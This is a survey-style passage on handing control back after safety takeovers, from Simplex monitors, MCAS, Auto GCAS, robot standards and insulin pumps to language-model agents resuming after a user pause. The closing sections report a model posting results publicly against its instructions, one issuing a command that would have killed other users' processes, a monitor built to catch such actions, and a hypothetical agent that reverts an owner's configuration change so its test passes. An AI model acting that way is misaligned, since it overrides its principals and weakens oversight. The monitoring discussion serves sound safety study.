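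Some of the lost performance may come from the presence of a safety layer rather than from switching. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a Simplex-style monitor on a simulated car driven by a model that takes camera images and text instructions. The monitor was meant to step in when the model drove in the wrong direction. Its conflict rules never triggered, but adding it still lowered the driving score when the model also received the improved text descriptions that the paper proposes. The safety layer had limited the model's commands and cut short its evasive manoeuvres. An experiment that measures the harm from switching therefore needs a comparison in which the safety layer is present but never takes over.

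### Learned and fallback controllers for an unknown plant

Calculating the waiting times above requires μ and λ, which an engineer normally gets from a model of the plant. Abbaszadeh Chekan and colleagues estimate the waiting times while the system learns the model. Their plant has several modes, such as a patient's responses to different treatments, and each mode follows its own linear equations with random noise. After every switch, the algorithm receives the next mode and decides how long to stay in the current one.

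In each mode, the algorithm uses a learned controller if it has enough data to certify it, and otherwise a fallback controller already known to be stable. Between one switch and the next, the expected squared size of the state must shrink by a chosen factor ᾱ, apart from an allowance for noise. To ensure this, the algorithm stays in the current mode for at least

(ln ρ + ln χ − ln ᾱ)/(−ln(1 − η)) steps

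and never less than one step. Here η is the share of the energy that the current controller is sure to remove at each step. The numbers ρ and χ measure how stretched the energy functions of the current and the next controller are, so they play the role of μ. With ρ = χ = 4, ᾱ = 0.5 and η = 0.2, the wait is 16 steps. The formula covers all four pairings of learned and fallback controllers, and the algorithm inserts the energy function that belongs to each.

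The certificate requires

(n + c)^(1/2 − ζ) ≥ log(2dt/δ)

where n is the number of steps spent in the mode so far, c a constant, d the number of state variables, t the time, and δ the permitted probability of error. The designer chooses ζ between 0 and ½. Since the right-hand side grows with time, a controller can lose its certificate if its mode goes unused for very long.

The total number of fallback steps is at most

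M · (log(2d · τ̄ · n_s/δ))^(2/(1 − 2ζ))

for M modes and n_s switches, where τ̄ can be read as the longest waiting time. This grows slowly, but it starts high. The best cost guarantee comes from ζ = ¼, which makes the exponent 4. With two modes, four state variables, a longest wait of 16 steps and δ = 0.05, the bound after 1,000 switches is about 95,000 steps, although the whole run lasts at most 16,000. After 100,000 switches it is about 281,000 out of 1.6 million. The true number may be much lower, because the bound leaves out the constant c, which counts towards certification.

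Waiting longer than necessary also increases the control cost. The expected extra cost relative to a controller that knows the plant exactly grows roughly as M^(1/4) · n_s^(3/4), plus a term for each switch into a mode with a higher control cost. The first part shrinks per switch as the algorithm learns, but the second doesn't.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions, namely that the algorithm observes the full state, starts with a fairly accurate estimate of every mode, and has a stable fallback controller for each. To calculate the fallback controller's waiting time, the algorithm uses that controller's energy function, which comes from an equation containing the plant's true dynamics. Those dynamics are supposed to be unknown, so in practice an engineer would need a cautious estimate instead.

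The switches are also changes between modes of the plant, not emergency takeovers, and the algorithm can postpone them until the waiting time has passed. A handback can be postponed in the same way, unlike an emergency takeover. The most relevant part of the result is therefore the pairing of a fallback controller followed by a learned one, which suggests how long to delay a handback while the system is still learning about the plant.

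### Repeated activation on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS that repeatedly regained control after its pilots intervened. MCAS followed fixed rules and was not a learned system. It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee describes MCAS in its 2019 final report on Lion Air flight 610. One activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. If a pilot used the electric trim switches on the control column, MCAS stopped and reset. It could activate again five seconds after the pilot released the switches if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack. On that flight the sensor's readings were wrong, so the condition for activation kept being met.

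The Ethiopian accident investigators' 2019 preliminary report on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shows how the movements added up. MCAS first moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units, where a lower number means more nose-down. The crew trimmed it back to only 2.4. About five seconds later, MCAS activated again and moved it to 0.4. Neither activation moved the stabiliser more than 2.5 units, but together they left it 4.2 units below its starting position. The crew brought it back to 2.3 and then disconnected the trim motor. Towards the end of the flight, the recorder shows two more short nose-up inputs from the crew, and about five seconds after them MCAS moved the stabiliser from 2.3 to 1.0.

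MCAS's five-second pause was a hold time, but no hold time could have fixed the problem. The dwell-time theorem assumes that every controller is stable, and MCAS was unstable with a faulty sensor. The limit on its movement applied to each activation separately, and a pilot's brief input restored the full allowance even if it had undone only part of the previous movement.

The redesigned function, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020, compares readings from two sensors and activates only once per high-angle event. It can activate again only after the measured angle drops, so a pilot's trim input no longer resets it.

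### Staying safe and settling down

Both sides of the dispute are right, but about different properties. In the two-error process, suppose the safe set contains every state with V_fallback up to 100, which limits x to 10 and y to 5. The fallback controller can keep the process in this set from any state inside it. Suppose also that a decision module gives the agent control whenever x and y have opposite signs, but switches to the fallback controller whenever the agent would take the process out of the set. From x = 1 and y = 0, the energy reaches 100 in about two seconds. The fallback controller then stops it from rising further, but the agent keeps regaining control and pushing it back up, so the process circles indefinitely with an energy between about 73 and 100. It stays within its limits, as Phan and colleagues would predict, but never settles, although the fallback controller alone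 would bring the energy from 100 down to 1 in 23 seconds.

A dwell time has the opposite weakness, because it reduces switching but can let the system exceed its limits. Suppose the agent receives control at x = 3.2 and y = 0 and keeps it permanently. Switching stops and the errors eventually disappear, but y first swings to about −5.9, beyond its limit of 5 in magnitude.

A safe set is enough when the only serious harm is leaving it. A rover that repeatedly stops and starts in front of an obstacle, for example, wastes time but hits nothing. A dwell time is enough when there is no hard limit and every controller, including the agent, is known to be stable. Designers need both when the plant has a hard limit and also has to return to a target. A microgrid's voltage, for example, must stay within its permitted range and must also stop swinging across it. In such a system, the safe set should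 determine when the fallback controller takes over, and the dwell time or hysteresis should delay only the return of control to the agent.

The two properties are harder to separate when the fallback controller has an internal state. An engineer may have calculated the recoverable region assuming that a PI fallback controller starts with a suitable integral. Repeated switching can leave the integral at a different value, and the controller may then fail to recover the plant from a state inside the region. Either the safety proof has to include the integral in the state, or the program has to set the integral to a suitable value at every takeover.

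## Who should approve the return? Practice in aircraft and industry

A hold time or a stricter threshold can delay a return, but someone still has to decide whether a program may return control without human approval. This question didn't arise in the traditional Simplex design because, as Phan and colleagues note, the fallback controller kept control permanently after a takeover.

That rule suited the purpose of Simplex at the time. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted factories to be able to replace control software without stopping production. They describe a plant that never adopted a better process because the last attempt to change the code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. If a new program failed under Simplex, the plant kept running on a trusted one while an engineer looked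 for the bug, so the new program didn't need to be back in control within seconds.

A person decided whether to try the new program, but the software determined when to switch to it. The new program first received live data and, where necessary, the old program's stored state, because switching without that state could disturb the plant. The system monitored the new program's output without using it, waited for the output to settle, and then switched. If several programs had to change over together and one switch failed, the system could abandon the upgrade and return to the old programs.

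At demonstrations, Sha and colleagues invited the audience to rewrite the software that balanced an inverted pendulum and insert any bug they liked. Automatic return would have given control of the pendulum straight back to the same faulty software.

### The case for automatic return

A learned agent usually does the main job, so the job stops or slows down while the agent is disabled. Phan and colleagues want control to return automatically so that the mission can continue. They add that automatic return allows a simpler fallback controller, which can concentrate on safety if it never has to finish the job.

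Approval also takes people's time. The fallback controller took over in 456 of the rover's 10,000 runs, so a person who had to approve every return would have been called at least 456 times.

Some returns are too fast for a person to approve. The microgrid's fallback controller returned control in less than 0.06 seconds. If the drone's remote pilot needed five seconds to look at a display and press a button, a two-second override would last seven seconds. The drone would fly 10.5 metres in that time, more than half the width of its arena. Conrad and colleagues found that longer overrides did more harm, so waiting for approval could make the handback worse.

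*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021), an earlier account of Black-Box Simplex, does not require human approval for a return, but notes that a safe holding pattern can give a person time to intervene. Waiting for approval in this pattern uses fuel and takes time but does not endanger the aircraft. A rover parked in front of an obstacle can also wait safely, but a drone in moving traffic may not be able to.

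*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a case where approval would add nothing. A fast but unverified program sorts a list, with a slow, verified program as backup. A guard lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A checker then reads the result once to confirm it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The fast program could safely try the next list immediately, because the guard and the checker together detect every possible error.

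Such a complete check is rarely possible for controllers. Sha points out that it may be impossible to tell whether a controller's command is correct, but a monitor can predict whether the plant would stay within its stability margin. Simplex accepts any command that passes this check, even though the command could still be wrong. A person can improve on this only by catching a problem that the check misses.

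### When the monitor cannot detect the cause

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use the incident to introduce runtime assurance. In this example, the pilot has the role that a learned agent has in other systems.

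Auto GCAS ends its manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. It checks the flight path and the ground but not the pilot's condition. It would therefore return control to a pilot who had caused the dive by losing consciousness and was still unconscious. The aircraft would keep some protection, because Auto GCAS could take over again if the aircraft dived again.

Requiring the pilot to press a button before control is returned would confirm that the pilot is conscious. But the fallback controller would have to fly the aircraft until the pilot pressed it. The F-16 system has a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, which no aircraft can sustain indefinitely. A designer who wants the pilot's approval would also need a fallback controller that can hold level flight.

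Other causes are just as hard for a monitor to detect. For example, a computer may need a restart, and Hobbs and colleagues mention systems in which a human operator supervises the reset before the primary controller can resume. A loose cable might also corrupt a drone's camera images and trigger a takeover. The drone's decision module could then return control because it finds the surrounding airspace clear, whereas a technician could find the loose cable.

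If a network is retrained during an override, it returns with new weights, and whether to approve those weights is a separate question from whether to return control. Gao and colleagues treat validating new weights, releasing them and activating them on a robot as separate steps. Phan and colleagues' design merges these steps by updating the network while the fallback controller is in charge, after which it can return control automatically. A company could keep the return automatic for the approved network and require an engineer to review new weights before they control the machine. Until the engineer approved them, the machine would not benefit from the retraining, and the old network might repeat its mistake.

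### Rules for autopilots

The US rule for autopilots in transport aircraft, section 25.1329 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, says that engaging the autopilot may cause no more than a "minor transient". A transient is a disturbance in the controls or flight path that neither the crew's inputs nor outside conditions explain. A minor one leaves safety margins largely intact and is well within the crew's ability to handle, though it may cause passengers some discomfort.

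This definition avoids the problem with judging a handback by the size of the jump in the command. An autopilot that turns sharply because the pilot selected a new heading is responding to the crew, so the turn is not a transient.

The limit on disengagement is the same as for engagement in normal conditions, but looser in rare or abnormal ones. The rule then allows a "significant transient", which may considerably reduce safety margins and cause non-fatal injuries, as long as recovery does not take exceptional skill or strength. A pilot can usually choose when to engage the autopilot, but it may have to disconnect at a bad moment.

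The Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular AC 25.1329-1C describes an acceptable way to meet the rule. Engaging the autopilot should cause no perceptible transient in steady flight, though a minor one is acceptable during a manoeuvre. The pilot should be able to engage the autopilot in pitch and roll with a single switch action. The cockpit then has to show clearly that the autopilot is engaged, and the switch position alone isn't enough.

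The circular also covers which mode the autopilot starts in. If the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) is on, the autopilot should start in the same mode or a compatible one. Otherwise it should start in a mode that disturbs the flight path as little as possible, for example by levelling the wings and holding the heading. These provisions reduce the chance that the autopilot will start smoothly but then fly somewhere the crew did not expect.

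None of this tests whether the fault behind an earlier disconnection has gone. The pilots have to judge that, using their instruments, the warnings and the view outside. (MCAS, which could reactivate without a pilot's decision, belonged to the flight controls and was not an autopilot.)

### Rules for robots

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It allows automatic resumption in two situations. If a robot has stopped so that somebody can enter the shared space, it may resume without further intervention only after that person has left. If a robot instead monitors its distance from people, it may resume once the distance is again at least the protective separation distance:

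S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person could move before the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the monitored space before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds. Unless the system measures the person's speed, the specification sets it at 1.6 metres per second, so the person could cover 0.64 metres in the 0.4 seconds before the arm stops. The arm moves 0.1 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking. Adding 0.2 metres for C and 0.1 metres for the two uncertainties combined gives a required distance of 1.19 metres.

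This calculation is like SOTER's for a vehicle approaching a wall, but it also accounts for the risk from the person's movement. It supports automatic return because the robot stopped when the person was too close, and the sensor can detect when the person is far enough away again. ISO included this material in its revised standard for robot systems, ISO 10218-2, in 2025.

A fenced robot is different because its gate sensor can show that the gate is closed, but not that the cell is empty. The robot stops when somebody opens the gate, but that person could walk in and close the gate behind them. ISO 13849-1, a general standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sets conditions for a manual reset in such cases. The reset must be a deliberate action, must work only if all the safety functions are operating, and must not start the machine by itself, which requires a separate start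 command. The reset button must also be outside the danger zone, where the operator can see whether anybody is still inside.

This approval is useful because of where the button is. An operator in a distant control room would also have to press a reset button, but would have no more information than the gate sensor provides.

### A learned controller takes over a plasma

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to confine hot plasma in a ring-shaped vessel. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network trained in simulation and used on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. A conventional controller started each experiment and held the plasma's position and current steady. At a preset time, this controller handed control to the network, which sent commands to 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

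Control passed to the network once in each experiment, and the researchers approved the transfer in advance when they set its time. They could not have approved it based on the plasma's condition at that moment, because a person needs a quarter of a second to react, and the network issues 2,500 commands in that time. The network is feedforward, so it had no memory that needed to be matched to the plasma.

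The method produced plasmas of several shapes, and held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once, without further adjustment after training in simulation. Degrave and colleagues describe selected experiments and do not report a failure rate for the transfer. The network received control after the conventional controller had brought the plasma to the intended starting state, so the transfer did not follow a fault. The experiments therefore show that a timed transfer can work from a well-prepared state, which is easier than resuming after an emergency.

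### Learned control of cooling plants

Cooling plants change slowly enough for people to approve individual commands. In 2016, a learned system at Google's data centres recommended settings for operators to apply. DeepMind (2018) explains in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators found this took too much effort and supervision. Google then gave the system direct control.

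The new system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and chooses the settings that its neural networks predict will save the most energy within the safety limits. It discards settings whose outcome it cannot predict with enough confidence. The remaining settings must pass two checks, one in the cloud and one in the plant's local controls. A person who approved every set of commands, one every five minutes, would make 288 decisions a day.

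Conventional rules take over if DeepMind's learned cooling system fails, and operators can also leave automatic mode whenever they want. DeepMind does not describe the conditions for resuming learned control or how often it resumed. The company reported average energy savings of about 30%. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% in later trials at two commercial sites.

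These results support automatic control between takeovers, but they offer little evidence about who should approve a return. Requiring approval only after an exit would involve far fewer decisions than requiring it for every command. It would also add little risk, because the conventional rules can run the plant for as long as necessary.

### Insulin pumps that ask for a blood test

The best evidence on strict return rules comes from the MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2016. In automatic mode, the pump uses a designed formula, not a trained network, to adjust background insulin based on readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. In manual mode, it delivers background insulin at preprogrammed rates.

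The pump leaves automatic mode if the sensor reads above 300 milligrams per decilitre (16.7 millimoles per litre) for an hour, or above 250 (13.9) for three hours. It also leaves this mode if it has delivered insulin at its upper or lower limit for too long, or if sensor data are missing, and the user doesn't resolve the problem in time. The pump can resume automatic control once the required conditions are met, which may involve the user pricking a finger, entering the blood glucose reading and recalibrating the sensor.

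These requests have a sound medical reason. Glucose may stay high because the tube under the skin is bent and no insulin is getting through. The controller would then order more insulin, which would not arrive either. The user can inspect the tube, and a fingerstick measures glucose without relying on the sensor.

But the work discouraged many users. *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world* (Berget, Messer and colleagues, 2020) followed 92 children and young adults who started using the system. The share of time they spent in automatic mode fell from 65.5% in the first month to 51.2% in the sixth, and 28 of them stopped using automatic mode altogether within six months. In a companion study, *Real world hybrid closed-loop discontinuation* (Messer, Berget and colleagues, 2020), those who stopped rated calibration difficulties, the number of alarms and the time needed to make the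 system work as the worst problems.

Neither study isolates the effect of the return rule. The sensor needed regular calibration even when the pump stayed in automatic mode, and many alarms had nothing to do with resuming it. Young people with higher long-term blood glucose at the start were also more likely to stop. Still, users complained about the same kind of work that the return rule requires, so an even stricter rule would probably have made more people stop. A check may make a return safer but leave users worse off overall if it leads them to give up a mode that controls their glucose better.

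Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's similar warning about unnecessary takeovers: a single false activation of Auto GCAS would probably make pilots switch the system off. Its designers therefore ranked avoiding harm and avoiding interference above preventing collisions. They also asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From these tests, the designers decided that a takeover counts as a nuisance if it happens more than 1.5 seconds before the aircraft must pull up. No comparable test seems to exist for how long people will put up with a delayed return of control.

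### When approval is worth the delay

The value of an approval can be estimated roughly. Let p be the share of returns that pass the automatic check but would still fail, q the share of those that the approver would stop, L the cost of a failed return, and c the average cost of asking. This cost includes the delay and any good returns that the approver refuses. Approval is worthwhile if

p · q · L > c

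Suppose 2% of returns would fail and the approver would stop half of those failures. Approval then prevents one failure in every 100 returns, so it is worthwhile only if one failure is worse than the burden of 100 approvals. It probably isn't worthwhile for a warehouse robot that might drop a box, but it is for an insulin pump that might deliver an overdose.

The most important number is q. If the approver sees only a green light from the monitor, q is close to zero, and approval wastes time however serious a failure would be. An operator who can see into the robot's cell, or a patient who can test their blood, has a much higher q. Asking too often may also lower q, since a person who has approved 98 good returns in a row may stop checking carefully.

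A designer can raise q by showing the approver why the takeover happened and what the agent proposes to do next. An independent measurement helps more than either, because the agent's proposal and the monitor's explanation may depend on the same faulty sensor.

Who approves the return should therefore depend on what caused the takeover, rather than on a single rule for all returns. If the monitor measured the cause directly, as when a person stood too close to a robot arm, it can also confirm that the cause has gone and return control by itself. If the monitor cannot identify the cause, the agent should stay disabled until somebody has investigated, provided that the fallback controller can wait that long. The same applies after several takeovers in quick succession, because the automatic check has already approved returns that failed. Gao and colleagues write that needing less human help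 may cut costs for robots in general, but that withholding help a robot needs can make it less safe.

The approver can be wrong too. Sha counts human operators among the components that nobody can verify, and gives the example of a patient who presses a button on a pump to get more morphine after surgery. The pump has to stay safe whatever the patient does. Likewise, a human approver should be able to refuse a return that the automatic check allows, but not force one that it rejects.

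## Returning a task to a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks on a computer. The model receives text, and sometimes screenshots, and writes the next action, such as clicking a button or editing a file. The surrounding software carries out the action, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. If a person pauses the agent, does part of the work and then presses "resume", that is a handback, and the control terms have rough counterparts:

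| Control term | Counterpart for a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Plant | The files, accounts, web pages and company systems that the agent can read or change |
| Command | One action, such as a click, an edit or a payment |
| Fallback controller | The user, or a system with fewer permissions |
| Internal state | The context, meaning all the text and images the model receives, and the computation on it |
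| Bump | A wrong action just after the return, such as undoing the user's correction |
| Return condition | Usually just the user's decision to press "resume" |
| Recoverable region | The states from which somebody could still repair any damage |

### Readable text, unreadable computation

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, write the context before step t as

C_t = (p, a₁, o₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

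where p is the original prompt, a an action and o what the agent observed after it. An observation o_i of some source R is stale at step j if it is still in the context but no longer matches what the agent would find by reading R again:

o_i ∈ C_j and o_i ≠ read_j(R)

The model's weights stay fixed during a task, so the context determines the computation, apart from some randomness in the choice of words. An operator can therefore give the same text to a new copy of the model, which rebuilds the computation from the beginning. The operator can also find and delete a wrong line, which nobody can do with the memory of the drone's network.

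An operator can read the model's context but can't see how much each line influences the model. If an early line gives a price as 100 and a later one gives it as 50, the operator can't tell which the model will use. Waiting doesn't help either, because there is no equivalent of the washout guarantee for a contracting network, in which the effect of old inputs fades at a known rate. A line stays in the context word for word until the software removes or summarises it, and a summary may preserve the wrong price.

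### What a browser agent knows when it resumes

Browser agents often need a person to enter a website password. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, about a product the company has since withdrawn, explains that the agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. When the user returned control, the agent tried to resume where it had stopped. If that failed, it might have to set up the run again or ask the user to repeat the takeover.

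Suppose the agent is buying a train ticket for Friday. The user takes over to log in, notices that Friday is wrong and changes the date to Saturday. When the agent resumes, it can take a new screenshot, but the payment page may not show the date. Even if it does, the agent's context still contains the instruction to travel on Friday, so the agent may change the date back. Hiding the whole takeover from the agent protects the password but also hides the date change, which the agent needs to know about.

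OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the help page for the replacement, describes a narrower way to protect passwords. The user types the login details into a secure form that sends them directly to the remote browser without exposing them to the model. The agent then resumes in the signed-in session. Users can also take full control through a link, for instance when the agent is stuck, but OpenAI doesn't explain what the agent observes during the takeover or what information it receives about it afterwards.

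OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* promised that an interrupted agent would resume with the new information and without losing its progress. This is plausible for information the user types into the chat, which goes directly into the context, but a change the user makes by hand while the software takes no screenshots does not go directly into the context.

AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists a visible record of the agent's actions and notes that the agent could sometimes go ahead without the feedback it had requested. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that, in the newer cloud browser, the agent asked the reviewer to take over, but the interface had frozen.

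Research systems have tried giving the agent a fuller account of what happened while it was paused. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that shows each proposed action for up to five seconds and carries it out unless the user objects. When the user pauses the agent, the extension records what they click and type. A language model removes irrelevant actions and rewrites the rest in the agent's format, and the agent receives the full list when it resumes. Such a list should mark which actions were the user's, to avoid self-delusion, which arises when a model mistakes someone else's choices for its own. It also needs a filter for passwords, since it includes typed text.

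*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) relies more on the user. When a user takes control of the browser, the interface displays an instruction to notify the agent of any changes. This protects privacy well, but if the user changes a travel date and forgets to mention it, the agent will still have the old date.

### Studies of pausing and resuming

Huq and colleagues tested CowPilot on 27 web tasks, with three of the researchers acting as users:

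| Who did the task | Success | Agent's actions per task | Person's actions per task | Tasks the agent finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 | 48% |
| GPT-4o and a person | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 | 52% |
| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 | 4% |
| Llama 8B and a person | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 | 5% |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 | None |

With GPT-4o, a person needed about one action per task instead of ten, and the pair succeeded slightly more often than people working alone. But the share of tasks in which the agent took the final step (last column) rose only from 48% to 52%, so most of the gain in success came from tasks that the person finished. The agent may have saved work earlier in those tasks, but the results are stronger evidence that it helps for a person to take over than that it helps to return the task to the agent.

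Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, collected 400 CowPilot sessions from 20 people, who each did ten set tasks and ten of their own choice. For each person, they calculated a handback rate:

handback rate = interventions after which the agent acted again / all interventions

An algorithm then sorted the 20 people into four groups. One group rarely intervened. Another stepped in late, and its members usually finished the task themselves. A third intervened often and alternated with the agent, and a fourth made short, early corrections and consistently returned control. The sample was small and the number of groups was set in advance, so other samples might divide differently. The rate also measures only whether the agent got control back, so a person who corrects one field and then watches the agent undo the correction still counts as having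 handed back successfully.

In the same study, Huq and colleagues trained models to predict when a person would intervene. Their best model was right at 85.3% of steps, the same as a rule that always predicts no intervention, but unlike that rule it found some of the interventions. Sixteen people then tried an agent that asked for help when such a model expected an intervention. They rated it 36.8% higher on average than CowPilot had been rated earlier, but only four of them had used both systems. These models could improve the timing of takeovers, but they don't predict when returning the task to the agent will succeed.

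A return also depends on whether the agent can take in new information partway through a task. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested six models on 165 web tasks. About 60% of the way through its original sequence of actions, the agent received a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six, succeeded in 55% of tasks with an added requirement, compared with 13% when it never received the message. Most successes came within ten actions of the message.

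The study doesn't compare these results with those of an agent that had the complete request from the start, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures the interruption caused. In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times on a map when the user gave a new starting point. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the form, so its answer used the old route.

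In Zou and colleagues' tests, the user sends messages but never touches the page. A full handback also involves changes to the page. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use professional software, includes a mode in which an expert takes over to correct an error, then returns control, and the agent continues from the changed state.

Mozannar and colleagues used a second language model to play the user on 162 question-answering tasks. When this simulated user had extra information about each task, success rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. It could comment on plans and answer requests for help, but it never took over the browser. It also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so part of the gain came from its own answers.

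Twelve real users then tried Magentic-UI, and three were disappointed that it didn't adopt their changes to the plan. Four wanted to correct a step that the agent had already completed and continue from there. The software can easily restore the agent's context to that step, but doing so doesn't cancel an order the agent has already placed on a website.

Some users edit shared work without pausing the agent. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) examines when these users expect the agent to adopt their edits. Without a pause, the agent has no single moment for a return check and may need to check for changes before every action.

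### A configuration file changes during the pause

Suppose an agent maintains an online shop. It has read a configuration file that sets free shipping for orders of 100 or more, and it has planned three steps: write a test that checks that shipping is charged on an order of 60, correct the banner on the home page, and publish the site. During a pause, the owner lowers the threshold in the file to 50.

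If the agent resumes from its old plan, the new test fails because the shop now ships an order of 60 free. The agent may conclude that the file is wrong and change the free-shipping minimum from 50 back to 100. The test then passes, the banner matches the file, and the agent publishes the site without the owner's change. Its later checks can't reveal the mistake, because the file now matches the agent's outdated memory.

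The example extends one by Liu, Fang and Qian. Their coding agent had read a threshold of 100 before somebody lowered it to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When they asked about an order of 60, the agent wrongly answered that the order didn't qualify.

**A summary of changes.** The owner can tell the agent about the new threshold, or a program can list everything that has changed since the pause. Liu, Fang and Qian compared several kinds of notice on 40 question-answering tasks. In each task, the agent read a file containing a false fact, and the test program then restored the true one. The agent passed if its answer used the restored file:

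| Help with the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| An alert naming the changed file | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The old and new text side by side | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Automatic repair of the context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered every question correctly when the files never changed, so the failures came from the stale readings. Alerting the models to a change helped much less than giving them the exact changes. For the shop, "the threshold is now 50 instead of 100" is therefore a better notice than "the configuration file has changed." A summary that the owner writes from memory may still leave something out.

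The alert worked mainly when the agent opened the file again. In the GLM 5.2 runs, the agent was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file after an alert, and in only 6 of the 22 where it did not. The agent chose whether to reread, so the two groups of tasks may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large. Software that resumes an agent could require it to reread the file.

The automatic repair system, Concord, keeps a digital fingerprint of every file the agent reads. When a file changes slightly, Concord corrects the old text in the agent's context, and after a larger change it removes the old text and makes the agent read the file again. With GLM 5.2, this used about 390,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 663,000 for the side-by-side text.

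Concord would not yet be enough for the shop. The tested version detects only edits made through one editing tool, so it would miss changes the owner made in an ordinary text editor. It also does not update the agent's plans and summaries, so the context would show the new threshold of 50 next to an outdated plan to test that an order of 60 pays for shipping. The agent therefore has to write a new plan after rereading the file.

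Starting a new session with an empty context removes the agent's old interpretation and plan. It also removes everything useful from the conversation, such as the owner's earlier request not to touch the payment page. Clearing the drone network's memory involves the same trade-off.

An outdated fact can also come back from outside the conversation. Coding agents usually start a session by reading an instruction file that describes the project. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the model receives this file as an instruction but receives the code only as tool output. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that text hidden on a web page can't redirect them. If the shop's instruction file still gives the threshold as 100, an agent starting a new session may use that value instead of the one in the configuration file.

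The paper's remedy is to add one sentence telling the agent that existing code takes precedence when the code and documentation disagree. Across 40 projects, two agents went from following the outdated documentation in most choices to following the code in nine out of ten. The sentence would be harmful if the documentation were right and the code wrong.

*Codified Context* (2026) describes another safeguard, a program that runs at the start of each session and warns the agent if code has changed without a matching update to its description. The project added it after outdated documents led agents, at least twice, to write code that conflicted with recent changes. Those errors appeared only in testing.

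In a shadow-mode trial, the agent proposes changes but has no write access. The owner might spot a wrong banner among the proposals. But the agent can't add its test to the project, so it never sees the test fail and may never propose the most harmful change, which is changing the 50 back to 100.

A separate copy of the project solves this. The agent can edit and test the copy freely, and the owner compares it with the original before accepting any changes, so the altered threshold shows up as a changed line. The software's permissions have to keep the agent inside the copy, because a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request that the agent weighs against others (*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 2026).

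The owner could combine the remedies by giving the agent a list of changes, having it read the changed files and write a new plan, and letting it carry out the plan in a copy. A new session makes more sense if the changes have left little of the old conversation useful.

### Restoring a model after its developer stopped it

A developer can also stop a model for all its users and restore it later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes such a return for a model designed to work unattended for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. In one case it posted results on a public GitHub page, although its instructions were to post them only on Slack.

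OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it:

1. It built new tests from the failures it had observed.
2. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.
3. It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session.
4. It gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited internal access and kept monitoring. After several weeks, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

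This replay resembles the rehearsals of the third view, except that it starts from past situations instead of the present one. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not repeat its earlier action, because of randomness and because the company can't recreate each situation perfectly. A replay in which nothing goes wrong therefore provides little evidence about the monitor. A small number of replays is also weak evidence, as AutoIntervene's ten disturbed runs are.

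OpenAI's severity ratings are also open to doubt. One action the monitor missed was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, including any that belonged to other people. The command did no harm because it timed out, but the monitor might also miss one that worked.

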